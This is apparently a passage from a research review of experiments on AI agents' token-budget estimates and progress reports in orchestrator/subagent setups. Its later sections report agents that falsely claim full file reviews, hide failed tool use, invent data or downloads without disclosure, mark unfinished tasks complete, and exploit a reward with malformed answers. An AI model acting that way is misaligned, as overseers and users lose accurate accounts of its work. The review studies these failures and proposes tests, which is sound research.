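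### Independent review and outside forecasts

An independent reviewer can reveal how far a report departs from other evidence. Fichtner and Albanese cite a 2016 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office assessed 25 defence IT programmes itself and found that chief information officers' ratings had understated the risk in 19 of them. The auditors didn't need to know whether the officers were optimistic or evasive to find this gap. The study doesn't show that later ratings became more accurate, so we can't conclude from it that independent review improves reporting.

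The finding also affects the evidence on year-end spending, because Liebman and Mahoney measured quality with the same kind of rating. Their comparison between early and late projects still holds if officers overrate all projects equally, but it may not if they are more lenient toward some than others.

McEntire recommends that the person who receives a report should not also evaluate its author, because an engineer has less reason to please an independent quality team than to please a manager who controls promotions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues favour penalties for forecasters who are consistently and foreseeably wrong. These penalties would have to cover overestimates as well as underestimates, since penalising only overruns would encourage forecasters to pad their estimates.

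Flyvbjerg's main remedy for low forecasts is an outside forecast, which is based on the results of similar past projects rather than the details of the plan. If comparable railways overran by 45% on average, a planner given a $100 million forecast should expect a bill of about $145 million. The method corrects for both optimism and deliberate lowballing, so the planner doesn't need to know which caused the past overruns. Flyvbjerg describes its first use on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh, but one case isn't enough to establish how much the method improves accuracy.

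An orchestrator could make the same correction from the harness's usage records. If past security reviews used 60% more tokens than their subagents requested, it could plan for 48,000 tokens when the next one requests 30,000. It would have to keep updating that percentage, because a subagent trying to make its task look small could anticipate the correction and request fewer tokens.

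## Experiments on how AI agents estimate and respond to budgets

A subordinate can deliberately pad or lowball a request only if it has some idea of what it needs. In the slack experiments, the researchers told the students their exact costs. An AI agent starting a task has to guess how much it will need, and recent experiments show that it usually guesses too low.

### Estimating the remaining cost

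*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five models predict their own resource use. Making estimates during a task also uses tokens, which would distort the figure being predicted, so the researchers separated the two steps. An agent first does the task without a budget constraint while the harness records the resources used in each turn. The researchers then replay the record up to a given turn, show the same model how much it has used so far and ask how much more it will need. The model answers with a range, or with "impossible" if it predicts that the run cannot succeed within a stated budget. The researchers repeat this for every turn except the last and can check each answer against the rest of the recorded run.

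Suppose the recorded run is a security review that used 80,000 tokens. After 20,000 tokens, the model predicts that it will need another 25,000 to 40,000. The run actually used another 60,000, so the predicted range is too low.

Lin and colleagues used four settings: a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a search task, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse where the agent manages money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated more often than it overestimated at every stage of the run. On successful runs, the best model's range contained the true figure half the time in the warehouse, and no model did as well in the other settings.

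Skill at a task was only weakly correlated (about 0.35) with skill at estimating the budget it would need. On the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure 23% of the time, versus 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that its most capable subagent will give the best estimates.

The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. If an orchestrator grants tokens in small top-ups, a subagent on a hopeless task will probably keep reporting that it can finish, and the orchestrator will keep granting tokens. The soft budget constraint has the same result, but here it happens even though nobody understated the budget needed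 to get the task started.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule can save this many tokens because a single warning stops the run, even if most of the model's other answers are optimistic.

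The models differed in how readily they warned that a run would fail. GPT-5.2 Instant would have stopped 124 of its 215 failed runs and saved the most tokens, but 6.6% of its answers on successful runs were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-alarm rate of 2.2% and would have saved the least. The savings would be smaller in a live system because these figures exclude the tokens used to ask for an estimate on every turn. On the search task, stopping early would have saved almost nothing because most runs ended before a warning came.

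Simple arithmetic can sometimes replace the model's estimate. In the warehouse, where every run lasts 12 turns, Lin and colleagues multiplied the average amount used per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually predicted storage use better than this calculation did, especially early on, but for money the calculation was often about as accurate. The harness could do the same arithmetic with almost no computation, but only for tasks whose length it knows in advance.

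### Variation between runs of the same task

Some error in estimating token use is unavoidable, because an agent rarely uses the same number of tokens when it repeats a task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repairs. Across a model's four runs of the same repair, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

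Success rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the second fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used many tokens, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Experts' estimates of repair time were also only a rough guide to token use. Of the repairs they expected to take more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair they expected to take under 15 minutes.

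To test whether agents could predict their own token use, Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run the existing tests, but told it to return an estimate instead of a repair. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models underestimated their use. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the estimate as on the repair.

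The prompt contained a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the example, using the two models that could still follow the instructions. Both models underestimated by even more, so the example did not cause the underestimates.

The way tokens were counted could explain part of the error. Bai and colleagues counted the whole conversation each time the harness sent it back to the model, and the models underestimated this input the most. An estimate that was accurate for the work itself but left out the re-sent text would be too low. But the models underestimated their own output too, and Lin and colleagues found the same bias when they counted only the new tokens in each turn.

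These results weaken the assumption in most of the economic models that the subordinate knows what it needs. A subagent knows more about its task than the orchestrator does, but it may still know little about how many tokens it will need. If a repair takes one million tokens on one attempt and two million on the next, even an honest subagent has no single correct number to request. The orchestrator can correct the average by scaling every estimate up, but scaling doesn't change their order. With a correlation of 0.39 or less, it would still often give the larger budget to the task that needs less.

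### The effects of a cap and of announcing it

If estimates are unreliable, an orchestrator can set a cap instead. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of enforcing a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it, in a study of 5,835 runs. In the main experiment, an open model with 30 billion parameters tried to repair each of 136 short Python functions four times under each of five conditions. On every turn, it submitted a complete program and was told how many hidden tests the program had passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two submissions.

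Adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's output regardless of what the sentence says, so Nabi and colleagues included a placebo, a neutral sentence saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Cap | Added sentence | Runs solved | Tokens per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated only | No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
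| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Silent cap with placebo | Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced cap | Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without comment lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved run from 13,720 to 1,179. Over the 544 runs in each condition, the model solved about 109 more without the cap and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 for each additional success. An orchestrator with many small repairs to make would do better with the cap because it could use the saved tokens on other repairs, but one that needs a particular function fixed might not.

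Much of the saving probably came from runs that would have failed anyway. A quarter of the baseline runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

Announcing the cap raised success by 4.4 points over enforcing it silently, but a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Success was therefore 2.8 points lower with the announcement than with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Under a tighter cap, the announcement lowered success by 4.2 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral line on every turn, and other wordings of the budget sentence didn't help either.

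The evidence on where to set a cap is less consistent. On a second set of 18 tasks, success rose from 63% with enough tokens for one attempt to 71% with enough for two and 82% with enough for four. But on the main set, the model succeeded in 57% to 62% of runs under a cap of 1,000 tokens and 54% to 61% under a cap of 1,532.

Nabi and colleagues tested only small open models on short repairs. The smaller of their two models solved 11% of one set of tasks without a cap and none with a cap. The agent also had few ways to economise, because it had to submit a complete program on every turn. An agent working on a large codebase can choose which files to read and which tests to run, so knowing its budget could be more useful. The main experiment also used only one neutral sentence, and that sentence's mention of an evaluation may have affected the model.

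### Showing the number of tool calls left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that budget information helped agents substantially when the budget was measured in tool calls. After each call, their software showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. On 500 repairs to real software, with a cap of 50 calls per task, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.4% with the display and 36.8% without it. It made about 46 calls per task in both cases. Raising the cap to 60 without the display helped slightly less than adding the display, with 53.2% solved.

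Several differences could explain why this result conflicts with the previous one. A model can count its tool calls more easily than its tokens, and these repairs required more planning. An agent that sees the limit approaching can also submit a fix before the harness cuts it off. But the display combined the count with advice on how to work with a high, medium or low remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 18.6-point gain came from each. Liu and colleagues also had no placebo group. Nabi and colleagues got a gain of 7.2 points from a neutral sentence, and an effect of that size could not explain all of the gain here.

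### Stopping with budget unspent

Agents also stop well before they reach their limits. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without the display on difficult web research questions. It made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 30 or 100, and its accuracy was 10.5% with a limit of 30 and 12.6% with a limit of 100. The researchers report that it stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or because it was stuck. With the display and a limit of only 10 searches, its accuracy was 12.8%.

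*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on ten models. Each run gave the agent a data set of 2.6 to 5.6 million items to process, with a limit of 5 million tokens and ten hours. That was too few tokens for a model to read every item individually, so the agent had to build something that used fewer, such as a program or a small trained model. In one extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the data with a tool that displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent ignored the warning, treated the 49 lines as the whole data set, answered those items and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

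From the record, the agent appears to have silently abandoned the task, but its mistake about the length of the file is enough to explain the unfinished work. A line of code comparing the number of answers with the number of items would have caught that mistake, which a penalty for unfinished work would not have corrected.

Other agents in the same study ran out of tokens. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the cap, although the agents could check their remaining budget at any time. Eight of those 21 runs had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script to label thousands of samples and used up its tokens soon afterwards.

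Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.50 to 0.80. On the task of judging how well products matched shoppers' searches, however, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only about half as high as it did when it judged each item individually. The cap had stopped some runs worth continuing and some that were not, and an orchestrator deciding whether to add budget would have had to tell them apart.

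### Dividing one budget among several problems

An orchestrator has to compare tasks as well as judge each one. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model six problems and one budget for all of them, set at either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. It also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to work out the best division in hindsight.

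That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In one of the widest gaps, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.8 of six abstract puzzles under the tight budget, while the best division would have solved 4.9. No orchestrator could close the whole gap, because none has such complete information in advance. But with the looser budget and no tools, even an equal split would have beaten at least three of the six models. This comparison is also somewhat generous, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate attempts succeeded within that problem's share of the budget.

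Wang and colleagues then looked at problems that the best division of the budget would have given part of the budget to, but that the model failed to solve when it had tools. Under the tight budget, four of the six models failed most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. This explained 59% of such failures for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Tencent's Hy-3. Under the looser budget, four models failed most often because they stopped after partial progress, which accounted for 67% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem in the list than on the first, although the order was random.

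A single model can use too many tokens on one problem and leave too few for another, even when it has no competitor and gains nothing by doing so. If six subagents had used the same tokens in the same way, their usage records could have looked like hoarding. An uneven split is therefore weak evidence that subagents have an incentive to hoard.

Wang and colleagues found that making the agent look briefly at every problem before spending more on any of them helped in some cases. Under the tight budget, this rule raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on programming problems from 2.6 to 4.1 out of six. On mathematics, it lowered the scores of the other two models they tested. They suggest that a brief attempt reveals more about a programming problem than a mathematical one because the agent can run the code.

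### Padding or miscalibration

Students in the laboratory experiments asked for more than they needed, whereas AI agents' estimates are too low, as cost forecasts for railways and bridges were. The students knew the true cost and padded their requests deliberately, but an agent's low estimate may be a mistake.

A low estimate is strategic lowballing only if the agent stands to gain from it, for example by getting its task approved. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the model gave its estimates after the run was over, and in those by Bai and colleagues, nobody used the estimate to approve or refuse the work. Since the agents had nothing to gain from a low estimate, the most likely explanation is miscalibration, similar to the planning fallacy in people. Training could also have given the models a habit of sounding optimistic even when nothing is at stake.

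Lin and colleagues' attempts to train better estimators fit both possibilities. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of correct answers for the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, so training easily corrected much of the original error. Precise estimates were harder. Even after further training with rewards, the ranges it estimated contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

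When Lin and colleagues skipped the examples and trained the model with rewards alone, it either answered "impossible" to everything or produced malformed answers that exploited the scoring. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a reward can make a model's estimates stop reflecting what a task actually requires. It doesn't show that a model would overstate its needs to get more tokens.

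No published experiment appears to have agents request tokens for their own tasks from a pool too small for all of them. The closest is *SCARCE* (2026), in which coding agents bid against each other from limited budgets. The agents could remember earlier rounds, so some returned favours or stayed loyal to coalitions, but this became less common as bidding wars developed. Agents competed harder when one had a larger budget. Bids by GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 escalated over time under those conditions, whereas average bids fell when budgets were equal. However, these bids measure how much agents were willing to pay rather than how much they needed.

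The same distinction applies to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), where agents bid for shares of a single resource. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, as in the proportional scaling described earlier. But these agents have to pay for their shares, while a subagent that pads its token request under proportional scaling isn't charged for the extra tokens.

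A simulated market offers weak evidence that scarcity makes agents less truthful. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the odds that an agent would send a misaligned message were 58% higher when its stock was low. This estimate depends on which AI model classified the messages. With either of two other models, the increase was just over 30%, and the results were also consistent with no effect. Even if the effect is real, it is unclear whether agents short of stock misled others to obtain supplies or only checked their facts less carefully.

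### A test for strategic requests

Researchers could adapt Lin and colleagues' replay method to test whether a model's low estimates are strategic. They would use the same recorded run each time, so that the model has identical information about the task, and change only the consequence of its estimate. They could tell the model in one prompt that the estimate has no effect, in a second that the orchestrator will fund only the lowest request, and in a third that a larger request will bring a larger budget. If the model is merely miscalibrated, its estimates should be about equally low under all three prompts. If it is strategic, its estimates should be lower under the second prompt than under the first, and higher under the third.

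The condition with no stake is essential because a model can both underestimate its needs and pad its requests, and the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a security review needs 80,000 tokens, and the model estimates 50,000 when nothing depends on its answer. If it then requests 80,000 when a larger request brings a larger grant, the request looks honest because it matches the true need, even though the model has added 30,000 tokens to its own estimate. An orchestrator that compared requests only with actual use would miss this padding. If the model later learned to estimate the 80,000 correctly, the same habit could lead it to request 110,000.

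The three prompts would need to be similar in length and tone, given how much a neutral sentence changed Nabi and colleagues' results. Researchers would also have to run each condition many times, because the same agent can spend twice as much on one attempt as on another. A follow-up could have several agents share a real pool of tokens and record how many each requested and used, and which tasks had too few. Repeating this over several rounds, with each new grant based on past use, would also test for the ratchet effect.

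## Experiments on whether AI agents report their progress truthfully

Researchers can check an agent's report on past work more easily than its estimate of future token use, because the harness records every file the agent opens and every command it runs.

### Reviews of many files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a large collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a company's infrastructure settings (100), decide whether payments software is ready for release (221), check mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next few weeks of work (519). The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to explain how it scoped its review, so an agent that read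 only part of the material has an obvious place to say so.

Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. No cap cut short any of the 1,140 runs. Software then searched the output of the agent's tools for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as read if even one such line had reached the agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the agent's report using the list of unread files.

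Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these incomplete reviews (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 213 (27.5%), it made no such claim but didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in the remaining 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes the false claim or omits the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Both kinds of misleading report are silent abandonment, and those with the false claim also overstate progress.

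The models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it either admitted the gap (25 runs) or falsely claimed a full review (36 runs). Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but didn't mention the gap in 54 runs. An orchestrator that checked only for false statements would find little wrong with Grok's reports, even though three-quarters of those on incomplete reviews were misleading.

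To test whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four serious defects in each collection. Agents missed 58% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32% in runs where they read every file. They missed 77% in runs where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reports at least knew that the review was incomplete.

The test for whether an agent has read a file is lenient. Among runs that passed it for every file, 18% had read fewer than half of the lines. On the other hand, Smyth and colleagues used large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, not agents' work in general.

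### Requiring or forbidding subagents

Smyth and colleagues also tested how delegation affects these reports. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each did the five tasks 20 times under each of two instructions, for 1,200 runs in total. One instruction required the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings, and the other forbade subagents. The agents complied in every run. The files and the rest of the prompt were identical. A file counted as read if the orchestrator or a subagent had read it.

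Delegation led to more thorough reviews. The average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines from 67.0% to 87.3%. Agents reported 49.9% of the planted defects without subagents and 69.6% with them. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, show that the number of misleading reports also fell.

| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
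| Every file read | 258 | 405 |
| Files unread, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Files unread, gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Files unread, full review claimed | 207 | 98 |
| All runs | 600 | 600 |

Agents gave misleading reports in 46% of runs without subagents and 30.5% of runs with them. The rate was lower with subagents because agents completed more reviews. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. Explicit false claims became less common, but omissions rose from 20% of incomplete reviews to 44%, and agents almost never admitted that a review was incomplete.

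With subagents, between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading, although the 83%, for Claude Opus 5, comes from only six reviews. Most of the change came from the Claude models, which admitted the gap in 56 of 159 incomplete reviews when they worked alone but in only 10 of 85 when they delegated. The GPT models rarely admitted a gap under either instruction.

The misleading share of incomplete reviews could have risen without delegation making any agent less honest. Suppose that 100 reviews are incomplete without subagents, of which 20 admit the gap and 80 are misleading. If subagents complete the 20 that admit the gap and 30 of the misleading ones, all 50 that remain incomplete are misleading, although no agent has changed how it reports. This could explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, subagents would have had to complete mainly reviews whose gaps the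 agent would otherwise have admitted. If they had completed both groups at the same rate, about 38 admissions would have remained instead of 12.

Another possibility is that the orchestrator often didn't know about the gap. Suppose it divides the 100 files of the security audit among four subagents, and one of them reads only 20 of its 25 files. If that subagent returns its findings without mentioning that it skipped the other five, the orchestrator, relying on what it received, may falsely report that the team reviewed all 100. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

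The experiment can't show whether the subagents hid the gaps or the orchestrator left them out, because Smyth and colleagues judged the orchestrator's report to the user and not the subagents' reports to the orchestrator. Their harness did save the subagents' tool calls, so someone could compare each subagent's report with its tool calls. If the subagents hid the gaps, the orchestrator should audit the subagents. If they disclosed the gaps and the orchestrator omitted them, the user needs a check on the orchestrator. In either case, the harness could attach its own list of unread files to the final report.

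### Tasks that cannot succeed

An earlier study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed because, for example, a file reader was broken, a file lacked the answer or a document did not exist. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer disclosed the problem. When an agent's report suggests success that its actions did not achieve, the researchers call it upward deception, because a subordinate is misinforming a superior.

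When the file reader was broken, the share of answers that concealed the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another group of tasks, the agent could not open the file it needed, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. In 90% of these cases, GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without disclosing it. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

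Changing the prompt to discourage such behaviour had only a limited effect. Guo and colleagues also found more deception when the task required a strict output format. An agent that must answer A, B, C or D has no obvious way to report that it couldn't open the file. An orchestrator that requires its subagents to report in a fixed format can avoid this by including a field for failures.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) came closer to testing an incentive. In one experiment, seven models had to write research reports from empty or nearly empty data files. One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and the other left those instructions out. Each model did three such tasks three times with each version.

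The models invented data about equally often under both prompts, in 36 of 63 runs with the extra instructions and 35 of 63 without. But they hid this in 13 runs (20.6%) with the instructions and 2 (3.2%) without. The instructions therefore affected whether the models disclosed invented data much more than whether they invented it. Because the instructions banned reporting failure, they were far stronger than a budget warning such as AORCHESTRA's countdown, which allows a subagent to report "partial". The experiment doesn't show that a countdown would have the same effect.

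Yang and colleagues had people judge the reports, because a language model given the same checklists was less than 85% accurate. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about studies that use a model as the judge. The risk of misjudgment is smaller in OverclaimBench, because software had already identified which files the agent left unread.

### Status reports during a task

An orchestrator that grants tokens in small top-ups needs accurate progress reports during the work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested such reports in simulated customer service for a phone company. The agent had to end every message with a label for the stage it had reached: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software worked out the true stage by replaying the conversation and inspecting the customer's account and device settings.

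Four of the 12 models in the telecom test usually omitted the progress label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable label in 91% to 99% of messages before they had changed anything, and the correct label in 87% to 89% after they had finished. Between their first change and the end of the task, they chose correctly in only 6% to 12% of messages. When the agents that were least accurate during this period chose a wrong label, it usually named a stage they had already passed. Only 10% to 18% of their wrong labels claimed that the task was complete.

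Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had the opposite weakness. They were right in 74% to 100% of messages in the middle of a task but only 48% to 64% once it was complete. The figures for GPT-6 Astra do not count a formatting error that made all its labels technically invalid. The models' wrong labels at the end were always for an earlier stage. Part of the reason may be that some tasks end when the agent transfers the customer to a human, which a model may not treat as completion.

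Most of these errors understated progress, whereas an agent that had learned to look successful would overstate it. Understatement also wastes budget, because an orchestrator may keep granting tokens to a subagent that has already finished.

In a second set of tests, Wang and colleagues scripted the earlier conversation so that every model faced the same situation, with one step of a task done and another remaining. They then withdrew the tool needed for the remaining step and, at the same time, added a note that another system would handle it. The share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, and it rose for every model.

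A follow-up with eight models varied the two changes separately, and each tended to make false reports of completion more common. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may innocently use "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do. For example, a subagent that has fixed a program's tests and knows that another will correct the documentation can truthfully report that it is done, but the orchestrator may conclude that the whole release is ready. Separate status fields for the subagent's own part and the whole job would avoid this confusion.

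A subagent that reaches its cap on tool calls before finishing its task is in a similar position to one that has lost a tool, since neither can do the remaining work. If models respond to both situations in the same way, caps could increase false reports of completion even when an honest report carries no penalty, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Asking an agent again whether it has finished is a poor check. Researchers repeated the question in 820 cases where a model had wrongly reported completion, and the model gave the same wrong answer every time. When they deleted the earlier answer from the conversation, no model was right more than 0.6% of the time, so consistency with that answer doesn't fully explain the errors.

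Missing status reports can also end more sessions early than false ones. In a separate trial, the harness ended a session if the agent omitted its status or reported completion. Missing reports ended 22.7% of sessions early, while false reports of completion ended 1.6% early.

### Pressure and query limits

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 257 everyday tasks, such as sorting email or returning a purchase, to create 477 versions with added pressure, and compares each with the same task without the pressure. The pressure could be an order from an authority, a threat to retire the agent, a sponsor's interests, a faulty tool or file, a user's hope for a certain answer, or a limit on resources.

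In *AgentDecept*, the share of runs judged deceptive across nine models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same Claude model falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In *AgentDecept*, something often goes visibly wrong, such as a failed payment, while in a long file review nothing fails and the agent just stops early, so a model that reports obvious failures honestly may still misreport unfinished work.

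The resource limit appears in 55 of the 477 versions. The harness limits the number of read requests to a service such as Gmail and rejects any beyond that. The agent can still take other actions and report that it could not check something. In one task, it must find which trip has the fewest photos in a friend's emails, but it can query Gmail only once.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, working under such a limit, had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. False reports like this were not especially common. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 FlashX and Qwen 3.8 Flash worked for many turns on the tasks with limits and produced relatively few deceptive reports.

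These results don't show whether the limit caused any of the false reports. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge runs without pressure as background, but published deception rates only for the versions with pressure. Gemini might have made the same claim with unlimited queries. The prompt for these tasks can also say that completing one counts 1,000 times more than returning an incomplete result, which is a separate incentive. And a limit on queries differs from a token budget, because the agent can still reason and write at length.

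### Training that rewards apparent success

Models may report falsely because training rewarded them for it. Developers often give a model a single score for a whole task, and an evaluator who can't check the details may give a higher score to a report that claims full success than to one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

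Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such training makes a model's honesty depend on what it expects the grader to reward. They used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. For each version, they trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finished tasks and company leaders who preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

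| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is strong evidence that training can produce the incentive the economic models assume, even though nobody pays the agent. But Højmark and colleagues tested unreleased versions of one model, and they measured whether it broke promises, not whether it overstated its progress.

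OpenAI later tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate might have been higher without the training. Training models to admit that a task is impossible may also do little to make them honest about leaving a possible but tedious task unfinished.

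### Misgeneralised goals and poor tracking

Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, that a model could learn the wrong goal even if no evaluator rewarded a false report. If the model always finished its work during training, aiming to do the work and aiming to report it as finished would have earned the same score, so it might have learned only to report. The difference would first appear on a longer task that it didn't finish. Their results fit both explanations.

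A third possibility is that the agent has lost track of what it did. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single flawed proof to check. In some runs, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form, then approved the proof and claimed that every step had a justification, although that one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. Sonthalia and colleagues' agent also misjudged how much work there was when it mistook 49 lines for a whole data set.

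Poor tracking fits the errors in the customer service test, most of which understated progress. It explains the OverclaimBench results less well, because false claims of a full review were roughly as common among agents that had seen under 10% of the material as among those that had seen almost everything. An agent is unlikely to lose track of that much unread material, though it could have misjudged the size of the collection at the start. OverclaimBench also can't show whether agents sometimes understate their progress, because Smyth and colleagues did not look for agents that read every file and reported reading fewer.

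Knowing the true stage does not guarantee a correct report either. In the scripted tests, adding the true stage to the prompt made little difference for most models. Many of the failures in these tests were missing reports or tool calls in place of reports, and an agent can make either mistake even when it knows which stage it has reached.

### Effects of a tighter budget

A tighter budget would probably produce more misleading reports even if it didn't affect agents' honesty, because they would leave more work unfinished. On OverclaimBench, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete and 80.4% of those were misleading, so about 55% of all runs were misleading. If a cap left 90% of reviews incomplete and agents hid gaps at the same rate, 72% of all runs would be misleading. Researchers have to compare reports on the same amount of unfinished work to learn whether the budget affects honesty.

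The three explanations lead to different predictions for that comparison. If training rewarded apparent success, agents should hide gaps more often under a tighter budget, because finishing the work takes tokens they may not have, while a false claim takes almost none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that limited budgets could make this trade-off more severe, but they did not test it. This increase in hidden gaps should be smaller if the agent learns that software will check its report against the transcript.

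If the model instead learned to write reports of finished work, it should make false claims whenever it runs out of budget before finishing, whether it has 10 files left or 60. The warning about a check should have little effect on these claims, but training on interrupted tasks should reduce them.

If agents misreport their progress because they track it poorly, the effect of a smaller budget is harder to predict. A shorter run leaves the agent with less to remember, so its reports might become more accurate. But an agent short of tokens might also skip checking what it has done. In either case, most of the errors should be corrected if the harness gives the agent a list of the files it hasn't read, whereas an agent that gains from hiding those omissions might ignore the list.

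No published experiment appears to vary an agent's budget and then check whether its report is true. Nabi and colleagues varied the budget, but their agents submitted code rather than progress reports. *AgentDecept* checks whether reports are true under a resource limit, but it doesn't give the rate of false reports without the limit. The claim that tight budgets cause subagents to overstate their progress is therefore untested.

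Researchers could first test this with the 55 *AgentDecept* tasks that have query limits and their twins. They would remove the bonus for completion, run each model on both versions and compare the rates of false reports. They could also stop a file review after 35 of 50 files, so that the amount of unfinished work is constant, then give copies of the agent different messages about the remaining budget and ask each copy for its report.

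## Records of overruns, lost work and false reports in agent software

Researchers designed the tasks in the experiments above. Bug reports and session logs cover work that people wanted done and failures that nobody planned. They are less useful for explaining those failures, because logs seldom show why an agent did something and nobody reran the jobs with a different budget.

### A catalogue of budget overruns

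*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agent software ran up costs its users had not intended. The cases come from 21 frameworks, which are software packages for building or running agents. In the costliest case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days while Claude Code was stuck in a loop, condensing its own conversation.

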